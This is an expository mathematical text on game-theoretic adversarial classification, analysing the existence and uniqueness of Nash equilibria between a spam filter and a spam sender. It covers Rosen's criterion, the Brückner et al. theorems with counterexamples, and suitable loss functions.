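Like Brückner and colleagues, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, study a game that is not zero-sum, but they arrive at mixed equilibria. In their game, a user is an adversary with probability $p$ and otherwise an ordinary user, whose behaviour follows a fixed distribution. The adversary picks an attack $v$ from a finite set, and the learner picks any rule that flags some behaviours and not others. The adversary receives a reward $R(v)$ whether or not it is caught, but loses $c_d$ if it is. The learner loses whatever the adversary gains and is also penalised for false alarms.

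Both players have finitely many actions, so Nash's theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium. Most cases of interest have no pure equilibrium, because the adversary could evade any fixed rule the learner used, and the learner could always flag any fixed attack.

Dritsoula and colleagues also work out the form of the equilibrium. The learner loses nothing by using only rules that flag every behaviour whose reward to an adversary exceeds some threshold. With 20 possible attacks, this reduces more than a million rules to 21. The learner randomizes over the thresholds so that more rewarding attacks are more likely to be detected. If $c_d$ is 4, for example, the adversary is willing to use two attacks whose rewards differ by 1 only if the more rewarding one is 25 percentage points more likely to be caught. The adversary mostly copies the frequencies of ordinary users, but only among the most rewarding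 attacks.

The two results differ because the players have different choices. Brückner and colleagues fix the form of the classifier in advance and let its weights vary continuously. Dritsoula and colleagues allow every yes-or-no rule, and two rules can be combined only by choosing between them at random. Their model also fits the spam problem poorly because, as they acknowledge, a spammer gains nothing from a message that the filter blocks before delivery, whereas their adversary keeps its reward even when it is detected. They consider the model more suitable for malicious apps, which can earn money before anyone removes them.

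A pure equilibrium can exist even in a zero-sum game about small changes to inputs, as in the linear game of Balcan and colleagues. The non-existence proof by Pinot and colleagues does not apply there because it requires a learner that can relabel any strip of the input space, which a linear classifier cannot do. It is unclear how far the positive result extends. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) reports that theoretical work on the equilibria of adversarial training had covered only toy models, such as linear classifiers and data with bell-shaped distributions. Balcan and colleagues call their equilibrium unique because any two equilibria of the game have the same classifier, though the adversary's actions may differ.

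## When the equilibrium is unique

The fixed-point argument shows that an equilibrium exists, but there can be more than one. The earlier game with costs $\tfrac{1}{2}a^2 - 2ab$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}b^2 - 2ab$ has three, even though each player's cost is strongly convex in their own action. A condition for uniqueness therefore has to limit how the players' choices affect each other. Brückner and colleagues derive theirs from a criterion that economists and mathematicians had used since the 1960s.

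### Rosen's criterion

Each player's cost has a gradient in that player's own action, which points in the direction in which the cost rises fastest. Multiplying each gradient by a fixed positive weight and stacking the results in one vector gives the pseudo-gradient of the game. For a learner and a single data generator, it is

$$g(w, \dot{x}) = \begin{pmatrix} r_L\,\nabla_w\,\theta_L(w,\dot{x}) \\ r_G\,\nabla_{\dot{x}}\,\theta_G(w,\dot{x}) \end{pmatrix}.$$

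The prefix "pseudo" is there because the two parts come from different cost functions, so $g$ is usually not the gradient of any single function. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, proved that a game has only one equilibrium if, for some choice of weights, its pseudo-gradient is strictly monotone. This means that for any two different pairs of actions $s$ and $s'$,

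$$\big(g(s) - g(s')\big)^\top (s - s') > 0 .$$

With one player, this inequality is strict convexity, because the slope of a strictly convex cost rises along any line. With several players, it extends the same idea to moves they make together. Rosen stated it for payoffs that players maximize, so economists call the property diagonal strict concavity.

The proof of uniqueness is short. Suppose $s$ and $s'$ are both equilibria. At $s$, no player can lower its cost by moving towards its own part of $s'$, a move that the convex action sets allow. Each player's gradient at $s$ therefore has a non-negative product with that player's move. Adding these products with their weights gives $g(s)^\top(s'-s) \ge 0$, and the same reasoning at $s'$ gives $g(s')^\top(s-s') \ge 0$. The sum of the two inequalities is

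$$\big(g(s) - g(s')\big)^\top (s - s') \le 0 ,$$

which contradicts strict monotonicity.

If the costs have second derivatives, the pseudo-Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives of $g$, offers an easier test than checking the inequality for every two pairs of actions. The pseudo-gradient is strictly monotone if $J$ is positive definite at every pair of actions, which means that $d^\top J d > 0$ for every nonzero direction $d$. Only the symmetric part of $J$ affects this product, so it is enough to show that all eigenvalues of $J + J^\top$ are positive. According to *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025), each player's payoff in a game that passes this test is also strictly concave in that player's own action.

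The game with three equilibria fails. With equal weights, its pseudo-gradient is $(a - 2b,\; b - 2a)$, and its pseudo-Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The direction $d = (1, 1)$ gives $d^\top J d = -2$. Other weights do not help, because the same direction gives minus the sum of the weights.

If the second player's cost is changed to $\tfrac{1}{2}b^2 + 2ab$, the lower left entry of $J$ becomes $+2$, the two off-diagonal terms cancel, and $d^\top J d = d_1^2 + d_2^2$, which is positive for every nonzero $d$. The only equilibrium is then (0, 0), and this would still be true if the coefficient of $ab$ were 200 instead of 2 in both costs. In the original game, both players gain from the product $ab$ when $a$ and $b$ are both positive or both negative. In the changed game, whatever one player gains from $ab$ the other loses, so neither arrangement is stable.

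*Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) gives a separate uniqueness condition for games that are zero-sum apart from terms a player does not control. The paper describes this condition as less restrictive than Rosen's because Rosen's criterion limits the cross derivatives of the payoffs. In these games, however, equal weights make the cross derivatives cancel, just as they do in the changed game, so the limit matters only when the players' interests are not exactly opposed.

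Rosen also described how players might reach the equilibrium, using differential equations for the rate at which each player changes its strategy. He proved that under his criterion the players approach the unique equilibrium from any starting point.

Game theorists still rely on the criterion. *The Game of Marginal Utilities* (2026), for example, proves uniqueness by checking Rosen's hypotheses and citing his theorems. Checking them is often the hard part. *Concave Pro-rata Games* (2023) shows that a game may not satisfy the criterion even when every player's payoff is strongly concave. *Equilibria of Fully Decentralized Learning in Networked Systems* (2023) studies a game that does not satisfy it in general. In extensive numerical tests, the game always satisfied it when the matrix describing the system was symmetric and strictly diagonally dominant, with negative diagonal entries. The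 paper proves uniqueness in that case for two players and conjectures it for more.

A prediction game with thousands of words and messages is far too large to test numerically at every pair of actions, so Brückner and colleagues look for properties of the losses, cost factors and regularizers that make the pseudo-Jacobian positive definite everywhere.

### The 2012 theorem

They start from the three conditions that guarantee an equilibrium: smooth convex losses, strongly convex regularizers, and compact convex action sets. Their theorem then guarantees that the equilibrium is unique under three more:

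1. The two losses have the same second derivative at every score and for both labels, $\ell_L''(z,y) = \ell_G''(z,y)$.
2. The regularization parameters satisfy

$$\rho_L\,\rho_G \;>\; \frac{\tau^2\; c_L^\top c_G}{\lambda_L\,\lambda_G}, \qquad \tau = \sup_{z,\,y}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|\ell_L'(z,y) + \ell_G'(z,y)\big| .$$

3. Either both players give each message the same cost factor, $c_{L,i} = c_{G,i}$, or the cost of editing one message does not depend on the edits to the others.

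Here $c_L$ and $c_G$ are the lists of the players' cost factors, and $z$ ranges over all scores that the players' actions can produce. $\lambda_L$ and $\lambda_G$ measure how strongly the regularizers curve. Each is the smallest eigenvalue of the regularizer's matrix of second derivatives anywhere in the action set. Both are positive because the regularizers are strongly convex.

The proof begins by splitting the data generator into $n$ players, one for each message. As noted earlier, this does not change the equilibria. The advantage is that Rosen's criterion allows a separate weight for every player, so each message can now have its own. Brückner and colleagues give the learner a weight of 1 and the player in charge of message $i$ a weight of

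$$r_i = \frac{c_{L,i}}{c_{G,i}} .$$

In the earlier example with a bulky and a small spam message, the learner's cost factors were 0.8 and 0.2 and the data generator's were 0.2 and 0.8, so the weights are 4 and ¼. These weights are used only in the proof. Multiplying a player's whole cost by a positive number changes neither its best response nor the equilibrium.

The pseudo-Jacobian shows how each player's gradient reacts to every player's action. The effect of an edit to message $i$ on the learner's gradient is

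$$c_{L,i}\,\ell_{L,i}''\;\dot{x}_i w^\top + c_{L,i}\,\ell_{L,i}'\; I ,$$

where $\ell_{L,i}'$ and $\ell_{L,i}''$ are the slope and curvature of the learner's loss at the message's score and $I$ is the identity matrix. The edit changes the score, and with it the slope of the loss, which gives the term with $\ell_{L,i}''$. It also changes the word counts that the slope multiplies, which gives the term with $\ell_{L,i}'$. A change in the weights affects the data generator's gradient in the same two ways.

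Brückner and colleagues therefore write the pseudo-Jacobian as a sum of three matrices. The first contains all the curvatures of the losses. The second contains the slopes of the losses and the minimum curvatures $\lambda_L$ and $\lambda_G$ that the regularizers guarantee. The third contains any curvature of the regularizers beyond that minimum. The sum is positive definite if the second matrix is positive definite and the other two are at least positive semi-definite, meaning that $d^\top M d$ is never negative for either matrix $M$. Each of the theorem's conditions guarantees the required property for one of the three matrices.

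### Why the losses must curve alike

Suppose that the learner changes its weights by $d_0$ and the data generator changes message $i$ by $d_i$. To first order, the score of the message changes by $\alpha_i = d_0^\top \dot{x}_i$ because of the weights and by $\beta_i = d_i^\top w$ because of the edit. The matrix of curvatures then contributes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\alpha_i + \beta_i)\,\big(c_{L,i}\,\ell_{L,i}''\,\alpha_i \;+\; r_i\,c_{G,i}\,\ell_{G,i}''\,\beta_i\big).$$

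If the coefficients of $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ in the second bracket differ, some moves make the product negative. For example, with coefficients of 1 and 3, $\alpha_i = 2$ and $\beta_i = -1$ give $1 \times (2 - 3) = -1$. If the coefficients are equal, the product is a square times a non-negative number.

The choice of $r_i$ turns the second coefficient into $c_{L,i}\,\ell_{G,i}''$, so the coefficients are equal whenever the two losses have the same curvature. The contribution becomes

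$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{L,i}\,\ell_{L,i}''\,(\alpha_i + \beta_i)^2 \;\ge\; 0 .$$

If the learner shrinks all its weights by 1 percent while the data generator enlarges every message by 1 percent, the scores barely change, so the curvature of the losses has no effect to first order. For changes like this, the proof has to rely on the regularizers.

Two functions have the same second derivative exactly when their difference is a straight line. The players' losses may therefore differ only by a term linear in the score. On spam, the learner's logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-z})$ and the data generator's loss is $\log(1+e^{z})$. These differ by $z$, so they meet the condition. On legitimate mail, both players have the loss $\log(1+e^{z})$, so the condition holds trivially.

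Brückner and colleagues call this a crucial restriction and warn that the equilibrium may not be unique if the players' costs differ arbitrarily. A real spammer's business gives no reason to expect the sender's loss to curve like the provider's. But the provider's loss is already a smooth substitute for a count of mistakes, so the provider could choose a substitute that curves like its estimate of the sender's loss. The curvatures need to match only up to a constant factor. If the sender's loss curves twice as much, halving the sender's whole cost function, including the regularizer, makes the curvatures match without changing the game.

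The equilibrium can still be unique when the losses violate the condition. Because the action sets are bounded, strong enough regularization outweighs any negative contribution from the curvatures. But the strength needed would then grow with the size of the action sets, which Brückner and colleagues want to keep arbitrarily large.

### How much regularization is enough

The matrix of slopes contributes

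$$\rho_L\lambda_L\lVert d_0\rVert^2 + \rho_G\lambda_G\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\lVert d_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{L,i}\,\big(\ell_{L,i}' + \ell_{G,i}'\big)\, d_0^\top d_i .$$

The first two terms come from the regularizers and are always positive. The last term describes how the players' moves interact and can be negative. If one player's loss rises as fast as the other's falls, the slopes add up to zero and the interaction disappears, as it did in the changed two-number game.

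Brückner and colleagues work out the eigenvalues of this matrix's symmetric part, after rescaling it to remove the weights. The smallest is

$$\rho_L\lambda_L + \rho_G\lambda_G - \sqrt{(\rho_L\lambda_L - \rho_G\lambda_G)^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{L,i}\,c_{G,i}\,\big(\ell_{L,i}' + \ell_{G,i}'\big)^2}\; .$$

Moving the square root to the other side and squaring shows that this eigenvalue is positive exactly when

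$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{L,i}\,c_{G,i}\,\big(\ell_{L,i}' + \ell_{G,i}'\big)^2 \;<\; 4\,\rho_L\,\rho_G\,\lambda_L\,\lambda_G .$$

No sum of slopes can exceed $2\tau$ in size. Replacing each of them with $2\tau$ gives the bound in the theorem.

The quantity $\tau$ measures how far the slopes of the two losses are from cancelling. If the losses have equal curvature, their slopes differ by a constant. If $\tau$ is also zero, the slopes sum to zero everywhere, so each slope must be constant and both losses must be straight lines. Any game with curved losses therefore needs some minimum amount of regularization to satisfy the theorem.

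The bound simplifies for the squared-length regularizers that Brückner and colleagues use. For these, $\lambda_L = 1$ and $\lambda_G = 1/n$, because the data generator's regularizer averages over the messages. If every cost factor is also $1/n$, then $c_L^\top c_G = 1/n$, the $n$'s cancel, and the condition is

$$\rho_L\,\rho_G > \tau^2 .$$

A provider with a million training messages needs no more regularization for uniqueness than one with a hundred.

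With unequal cost factors, the right-hand side becomes $n\,c_L^\top c_G\,\tau^2$. In the example with the bulky and the small message, the players have opposite priorities, and the bound is $0.64\,\tau^2$. If both players used the factors 0.8 and 0.2, the bound would rise to $1.36\,\tau^2$. The interaction is strongest when both players care most about the same messages.

The condition depends only on the product of the two regularization parameters, so one player's strong regularizer can make up for the other's weak one. If the sender is penalized only lightly for edits, with $\rho_G = 0.01$, the learner needs $\rho_L$ above $100\,\tau^2$. Brückner and colleagues find this intuitive, since a light penalty on edits makes the training sample unrepresentative of future mail, and a learner with poor data should regularize strongly anyway. Their argument makes the condition plausible, but the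 theorem concerns only the number of equilibria, and a learner that raises $\rho_L$ until the equilibrium is unique might shrink its weights so much that the filter misses obvious spam.

The provider also has to estimate $\rho_G$, and an overestimate can make the equilibrium look unique when it is not.

### Links between messages

The remaining matrix contains the regularizers' curvature beyond the guaranteed minimum. Without the weights $r_i$, it could never contribute anything negative. With them, it can if the regularizer links different messages. For example,

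$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

is positive semi-definite, but if the second row has a weight of 9, the direction $(2, -1)$ gives $4 - 20 + 9 = -7$.

Links like this could arise when a sender writes many messages from one template and editing each one differently takes a lot of work. A regularizer that accounts for this work would penalize differences between the edits. The theorem still applies if both players use the same cost factors, because every weight is then 1. If the regularizer treats each message separately, as squared distance does, the matrix splits into one block per message. A positive weight cannot change the sign of a block's contribution, so the players' cost factors may differ by any amount.

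Brückner and colleagues describe this condition as a technical limitation, but it restricts the kinds of senders they can model. The theorem covers players with different priorities among messages, and it covers senders whose edits are linked, but in general not both at once.

### The flaw in the 2009 theorem

Brückner and Scheffer had claimed a much broader result in 2009. Their theorem required strictly convex regularizers and convex, twice differentiable losses, one rising and the other falling with the score. It did not require matching curvatures or a lower limit on the regularization parameters. According to the theorem, the equilibrium would be unique even if a spam sender faced almost no penalty for editing emails and the email provider barely regularized its filter.

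Their proof also used Rosen's criterion. It split the pseudo-Jacobian into two parts, found that the relevant eigenvalues were non-negative for one part and positive for the other, and concluded that the sum was positive definite. According to a 2011 preprint by Brückner and colleagues, Kanzow noticed in 2010 that this step is invalid. For matrices that are not symmetric, positive eigenvalues do not carry over to a sum. Take

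$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A + B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 \\ 4 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues of $A$ are 1, and so are both eigenvalues of $B$, but the eigenvalues of $A + B$ are 6 and −2.

Kanzow's objection has a further part. Even if the eigenvalues of the sum were positive, the matrix might not be positive definite, which is the property that Rosen's criterion needs. The matrix $A$ already shows this, because the direction $d = (1, -1)$ gives $d^\top A\, d = -2$. The 2009 proof made the same mistake with the curvatures of the losses. For a single message with weighted curvatures $p$ and $q$, it relied on the fact that the matrix

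$$\begin{pmatrix} p & p \\ q & q \end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues $p + q$ and 0. But the matching product, $(\alpha+\beta)(p\alpha + q\beta)$, is negative for some moves unless $p = q$. The 2012 theorem repairs this step by requiring equal curvatures.

Brückner and colleagues wrote only that the earlier claim was now "unproven". An example constructed here shows that the 2009 theorem is actually false. Let the sample be one spam message with a single feature, $x = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The learner's loss is $\log(1+e^{-w\dot{x}})$, which falls with the score, and the data generator's loss is $\log(1+e^{w\dot{x}})$, which rises with it. The regularizers are squared lengths with $\rho_L = 0.001$ and $\rho_G = 10$, and the action sets are intervals wide enough not to matter. All the conditions of the 2009 theorem hold, yet the game has three equilibria:

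| Filter weight $w$ | Edited message $\dot{x}$ | Score | Learner's cost | Data generator's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7 | 0.08 | 1.38 | 0.36 | 10.5 |
| 12.6 | 0.22 | 2.81 | 0.14 | 10.0 |
| 6.0 | 0.82 | 4.91 | 0.03 | 6.7 |

In the top row, the sender removes almost all of the feature, and the learner puts a very large weight on what remains. That weight makes such heavy editing worthwhile for the sender. In the bottom row, the sender edits less and the learner uses a smaller weight. Both players have lower costs there, but neither can move the game from the top row to the bottom one by changing only its own action. The learner can do even worse if the two actions are mismatched. If it uses the weight of 6.0 against a sender who plays 0.08, the score is only 0.50 and the learner's cost is 0.49, higher than in any of the equilibria.

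The product $\rho_L\rho_G$ is 0.01 in this game, well below what the 2012 theorem requires. Brückner shows that, for logistic losses and equal cost factors, a product of at least 1 is enough to guarantee a unique equilibrium. Increasing $\rho_L$ from 0.001 to 0.1 raises the product to 1, and the game then has a single equilibrium, with a weight of about 1.55 and the message at about 1.28.

### A legitimate message with three equilibria

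Legitimate mail can also produce several equilibria, for a different reason. In another constructed example, the sample is one legitimate message with a single feature at $x = 0$. The feature could be how often a word appears compared with its average frequency, so it can be negative. Both players want the message to have a low score, and their costs are

$$\theta_L = \log(1 + e^{w\dot{x}}) + \tfrac{\rho}{2}w^2, \qquad \theta_G = \log(1 + e^{w\dot{x}}) + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\dot{x}^2 .$$

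Let $\sigma = 1/(1+e^{-w\dot{x}})$ be the slope of the loss at the message's score. Each cost is strictly convex in the player's own action, so the equilibria are the points where both derivatives are zero:

$$\rho\, w = -\sigma\,\dot{x}, \qquad \rho\,\dot{x} = -\sigma\, w .$$

Substituting one equation into the other gives $\rho^2 w = \sigma^2 w$. Either $w = 0$, and then $\dot{x} = 0$ as well, or $\sigma = \rho$. In the second case $\dot{x} = -w$, so the score is $-w^2$, and solving $\sigma = \rho$ for $w$ gives

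$$w^2 = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho} .$$

The right-hand side is positive only if $\rho$ is below ½. For $\rho = 0.25$, it equals $\log 3 \approx 1.099$, and the game has equilibria at (0, 0), (1.048, −1.048) and (−1.048, 1.048).

At one of the outer two equilibria, the filter treats the word as a sign of spam and the sender uses it less than average, while at the other, the filter treats it as a sign of legitimate mail and the sender uses it more than average. The loss is 0.288 at both, compared with 0.693 at (0, 0). Each player's regularized loss is 0.425 at both and 0.693 at (0, 0).

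If the learner follows one convention and the sender the other, the score becomes +1.099 and the loss rises to 1.386. Each player's total cost is then 1.524, and the filter blocks a message that both wanted delivered.

Relabelling the message as spam removes the outer equilibria. The learner's loss becomes $\log(1+e^{-w\dot{x}})$, so its best weight has the same sign as $\dot{x}$. The data generator still wants a low score, so its best $\dot{x}$ has the opposite sign to $w$. Only (0, 0) satisfies both, however small $\rho$ is. The legitimate message therefore has several equilibria because both players want it delivered and can cooperate in two incompatible ways.

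Conflict over spam can still fail to produce a unique equilibrium, as the message at $\sqrt{2}$ showed. Two convex losses can be exact opposites only if both are straight lines. The logistic losses are curved, so even on spam the players' interests are not completely opposed. The slopes of the two losses partly cancel on spam, where half their sum stays between −½ and ½. On legitimate mail the slopes are identical, and half their sum can be anywhere between 0 and 1. In a sample with both kinds of mail, legitimate messages therefore determine how large $\tau$ can get.

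### Sufficient but not necessary

The game with the legitimate message also shows that the theorem's condition is stronger than necessary. The equilibrium in this game is unique exactly when $\rho$ is at least ½, or $\rho^2$ is at least ¼. The cost factors and $\lambda$'s are all 1, so the theorem requires $\rho^2 > \tau^2$. As the action sets grow, $\tau$ approaches 1, so the theorem's bound on $\rho^2$ approaches four times the necessary value.

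The theorem is stricter because Rosen's criterion must hold at every pair of actions, including those that no sensible player would choose. When $w = \dot{x}$, the smallest eigenvalue of the pseudo-Jacobian in this game is $\rho - \sigma$. For $\rho = 0.6$, it is 0.1 at (0, 0), the only equilibrium, but about −0.13 at (1, 1), where the filter treats the word as a sign of spam and the sender of a legitimate message uses it anyway. Both players would want to move away from (1, 1), but the negative eigenvalue there is enough to make the criterion fail.

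Smaller action sets exclude some of these pairs and lower $\tau$. If both players must stay between −1 and 1, the slope $\sigma$ never exceeds 0.731, and the theorem guarantees uniqueness for any $\rho$ above that value. As the limits shrink further, the requirement approaches the true threshold of ½. A real learner would then have fewer filters to choose from, and would have to be sure that the sender was limited in the same way.

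Mathematicians have also looked for weaker criteria. *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium* (Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan, 2016) extends Rosen's property and derives a sufficient condition for uniqueness in some concave games. If a prediction game doesn't meet the 2012 bound, we don't know whether its equilibrium is unique until someone analyses that particular game. Running a solver from many starting points may reveal a second equilibrium, but even if every run ends at the same one, others may still exist.

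## Loss functions that meet the conditions

The uniqueness theorem does not specify the players' losses, so a provider that wants to rely on it must choose one for itself and one for the senders. Both must be convex with two continuous derivatives, and they must curve in the same way. Most standard losses in machine learning fail at least one of these conditions.

### Zero-one loss and hinge loss

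The zero-one loss is neither convex nor differentiable, and a game that uses it may have no equilibrium, as in the earlier threshold game. The hinge loss is convex, but on spam the learner's version, $\max(0, 1-z)$, has a kink at a score of 1, so the uniqueness proof does not apply. Two common repairs remove the kink, but the proof does not cover them either because their curvature still jumps. The curvature of the squared hinge drops from 2 to 0 at a score of 1. The Huber loss replaces the kink with a piece of a parabola, and its curvature jumps at both ends of that piece.

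Even a smooth version of the hinge would fail, because the two players' losses would bend at different scores. The learner's loss on spam would bend around a score of 1, and the data generator's mirror-image loss, a smooth version of $\max(0, 1+z)$, would bend around −1. At either score, one loss would curve while the other was nearly straight. Brückner and colleagues suggest that two losses have equal curvature whenever one depends only on $yz$ and the other is its mirror image, and they mention the hinge loss as an example. This is true only if the curvature is symmetric around a score of zero, which holds for the two losses they use in their classifiers but not for the hinge loss.

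### Nash logistic regression

In Nash logistic regression, both players have the logistic loss, and the data generator's version treats every message as if it were legitimate:

$$\theta_L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{L,i}\,\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i w^\top \dot{x}_i}\big) + \frac{\rho_L}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

$$\theta_G = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{G,i}\,\log\!\big(1+e^{\,w^\top \dot{x}_i}\big) + \frac{\rho_G}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \dot{x}_i - x_i\rVert^2 .$$

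These losses curve alike, as noted earlier. With $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, their common second derivative is $\sigma(z)\,(1-\sigma(z))$. The two players' slopes add up to $2\sigma(z) - 1$ on spam, which lies between −1 and 1, and to $2\sigma(z)$ on legitimate mail, which lies between 0 and 2. On bounded action sets, $\tau$ is therefore less than 1, and with the squared-length regularizers the equilibrium is unique if

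$$\rho_L\,\rho_G \;\ge\; n\,c_L^\top c_G .$$

If either player's cost factors are all equal, the right-hand side is 1 and the condition becomes $\rho_L \ge 1/\rho_G$. For example, if every $c_{G,i}$ is $1/n$, then $n\,c_L^\top c_G$ is the sum of the learner's factors, which is 1 by definition. A provider can then give legitimate mail as much extra weight as it likes without regularizing more.

Without legitimate mail in the sample, $\tau$ would be below ½ and a product of ¼ would be enough for equal cost factors. The theorem applies the worst slope sum to every message, which asks for more regularization than a mixed sample needs. The eigenvalue condition in its proof gives a sharper result. If a fraction $f$ of the messages is spam and the cost factors are equal, the equilibrium is unique whenever

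$$\rho_L\,\rho_G \;\ge\; 1 - \tfrac{3}{4} f .$$

For a sample that is half spam, this is 0.625.

### One spam email

A sample of one spam message with a single feature, $x = 1$, is enough to show how the equilibrium differs from ordinary logistic regression. If the regularization parameters $\rho_L$ and $\rho_G$ are both 1, their product is 1, so the equilibrium is unique.

A learner that ignores the sender minimizes $\log(1+e^{-w}) + \tfrac{1}{2}w^2$. The minimum is where $w = 1/(1+e^{w})$, which gives $w = 0.401$. In the game, both derivatives must be zero at once:

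$$w = \dot{x}\,\big(1-\sigma(w\dot{x})\big), \qquad \dot{x} = 1 - w\,\sigma(w\dot{x}) .$$

The solution is $w = 0.346$ and $\dot{x} = 0.803$, with a score of 0.278.

As in the earlier "prize" example, the sender edits in the direction opposite to the filter's weight. The sender stops at 0.803, where a further small edit would increase the penalty by as much as it would reduce the loss.

After the edit, each unit of weight adds only 0.803 to the message's score instead of 1, which makes weight less useful to the learner. But the edit also lowers the score, and the learner's loss is steeper at the lower score, which makes weight more useful. The first effect is larger here, so the learner reduces its weight from 0.401 to 0.346.

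The costs show what each player gains or loses:

| Situation | $w$ | $\dot{x}$ | Score | Learner's cost | Sender's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, no editing | 0.401 | 1 | 0.401 | 0.593 | 0.914 |
| Ordinary filter, sender's best response | 0.401 | 0.769 | 0.308 | 0.631 | 0.886 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.346 | 0.803 | 0.278 | 0.624 | 0.861 |
| Nash filter, no editing | 0.346 | 1 | 0.346 | 0.595 | 0.881 |

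If the sender adapts to the filter, the Nash weight gives the learner a slightly lower regularized loss than the ordinary weight, 0.624 instead of 0.631. If the sender does nothing, the Nash weight gives a loss only 0.002 higher. The filter blocks the message in all four cases, so the differences come entirely from the smooth loss and the regularizers, and the example cannot show which filter would make fewer mistakes.

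A learner sometimes responds to editing by raising its weight. With $\rho_L = 0.1$ and $\rho_G = 10$, the product is still 1, but the ordinary filter now has a weight of 1.63 and gives the message a much higher score. The loss is nearly flat at that score. When the sender's edit lowers the score, the loss steepens enough to more than offset the weaker feature, so the equilibrium weight is 1.66, slightly above the ordinary filter's.

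In the original example, if the sender could inspect the learner's filter before editing, the learner would choose a weight below 0.346 (derived in a later section).

### The Nash support vector machine

Nash logistic regression uses every training message, however easy it is to classify. If the equilibrium is not on the edge of the action sets, the learner's weights are

$$w^* = -\frac{1}{\rho_L}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{L,i}\,\ell_L'(w^{*\top}\dot{x}_i^*,\, y_i)\;\dot{x}_i^* ,$$

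and the slope of the logistic loss is never exactly zero, so no message drops out of the sum. In an ordinary support vector machine, messages on the flat part of the hinge loss do drop out. The few that remain, called support vectors, determine the filter. Such a solution is called sparse.

To allow sparse solutions, Brückner and colleagues designed a new loss, which they call the trigonometric loss. It starts from the perceptron loss $\max(0, -yz)$, a hinge loss with its kink moved from 1 to 0, and replaces the kink with a piece of a cosine curve:

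$$\ell(z,y) = \begin{cases} -yz & \text{if } yz < -\delta,\\[2pt] \tfrac{1}{2}(\delta - yz) - \tfrac{\delta}{\pi}\cos\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2\delta}\,yz\big) & \text{if } |yz| \le \delta,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } yz > \delta . \end{cases}$$

The constant $\delta > 0$ sets the width of the curved piece, and Brückner normally uses $\delta = 1$. Between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, the second derivative is $\tfrac{\pi}{4\delta}\cos(\tfrac{\pi}{2\delta}z)$. It falls to zero at both ends, so it is continuous where the curved piece meets the straight ones. The second derivative is also the same for both labels, so the losses of the learner and the data generator have equal curvature.

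Smoothing the kink also prevents a learner from getting zero loss by setting all its weights to zero. This is possible with the plain perceptron loss, which is zero when every message has a score of zero. The trigonometric loss is about $0.18\,\delta$ at that score, so the learner has a reason to tell the messages apart.

The Nash support vector machine is the prediction game with this loss and the same squared-length regularizers as before. A message on the correct side of the boundary with a score more than $\delta$ from zero has no effect on the learner's weights. Legitimate messages that score below $-\delta$ also stay unchanged, because the data generator's loss is flat there. In the earlier logistic example, a message with a score of −4 still moved slightly. How sparse the solution is depends on the data, since the data generator pushes spam scores down towards the boundary, where messages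 affect the weights.

The slope sums have the same limits as in Nash logistic regression, but they can now reach them, because the loss is exactly straight outside the curved piece. The condition for uniqueness is therefore a strict inequality:

$$\rho_L\,\rho_G > n\,c_L^\top c_G .$$

The condition does not involve the width $\delta$, although a narrower piece bends more sharply. If the action sets are large enough not to matter, doubling $\delta$ has the same effect on the filter's decisions as doubling $\rho_L$ and halving $\rho_G$, which leaves the product of the regularization parameters unchanged.

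### What equal curvature rules out

The table compares the standard losses, each paired with its mirror image as the sender's loss on spam.

| Learner's loss on spam | Convex | Two continuous derivatives | Equal curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | no | no | no |
| Hinge | yes | no | no |
| Squared hinge | yes | no | no |
| Huber | yes | no | no |
| Exponential, $e^{-z}$ | yes | yes | no |
| Squared, $(z-1)^2$ | yes | yes | yes |
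| Logistic | yes | yes | yes |
| Trigonometric | yes | yes | yes |

The exponential loss is infinitely differentiable, but at a score of 2 the learner's loss has a curvature of 0.14 and the sender's has a curvature of 7.39.

The squared loss always has a second derivative of 2, so it meets the condition even if the data generator wants a score quite different from the learner's. *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games* (Guo, Jordan and Lin, 2021) uses it as an example in a game where the data generator has a target value for each instance. However, the slopes of squared losses grow with the score, so $\tau$ depends on the size of the action sets. If the sets are very large, the theorem requires very strong regularization.

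Guo and colleagues also give an example with logistic loss, in which the data generator has a target label for each message. The logistic loss has the same curvature for both labels, so the condition holds for any choice of targets. In the spam game, every target is "legitimate". If the data generator instead wanted the filter to misclassify every message, the slopes would partly cancel on every message, and for equal cost factors a product of ¼ would guarantee a unique equilibrium. The theorem therefore requires less regularization against a data generator that wants every message misclassified than against one that, like the learner, wants legitimate mail classified correctly.

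Once the learner has chosen its loss, the condition leaves little freedom in modelling the sender. If the learner uses the logistic loss, the sender's loss on spam must be

$$\log(1+e^{-z}) + a z + b$$

for some constants $a$ and $b$. At very low scores, its slope approaches $a - 1$. A sender who no longer cares about the score once a message is safely through must therefore have $a = 1$, and the loss is then $\log(1+e^{z})$ plus a constant. With a larger $a$, the sender would go on paying to lower scores that were already safe. With a smaller one, it would want to raise very low scores. So even if a provider had good data on how spammers value different scores, it could use them only to adjust the scale of the sender's loss, through $\rho_G$ and the cost factors, and not its shape.

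Convexity also excludes the most realistic loss for a spammer. That loss would rise near the boundary and then level off, since the spammer earns nothing from a blocked message regardless of its score. A convex function can't level off after rising, because its slope never decreases.

### Kernels

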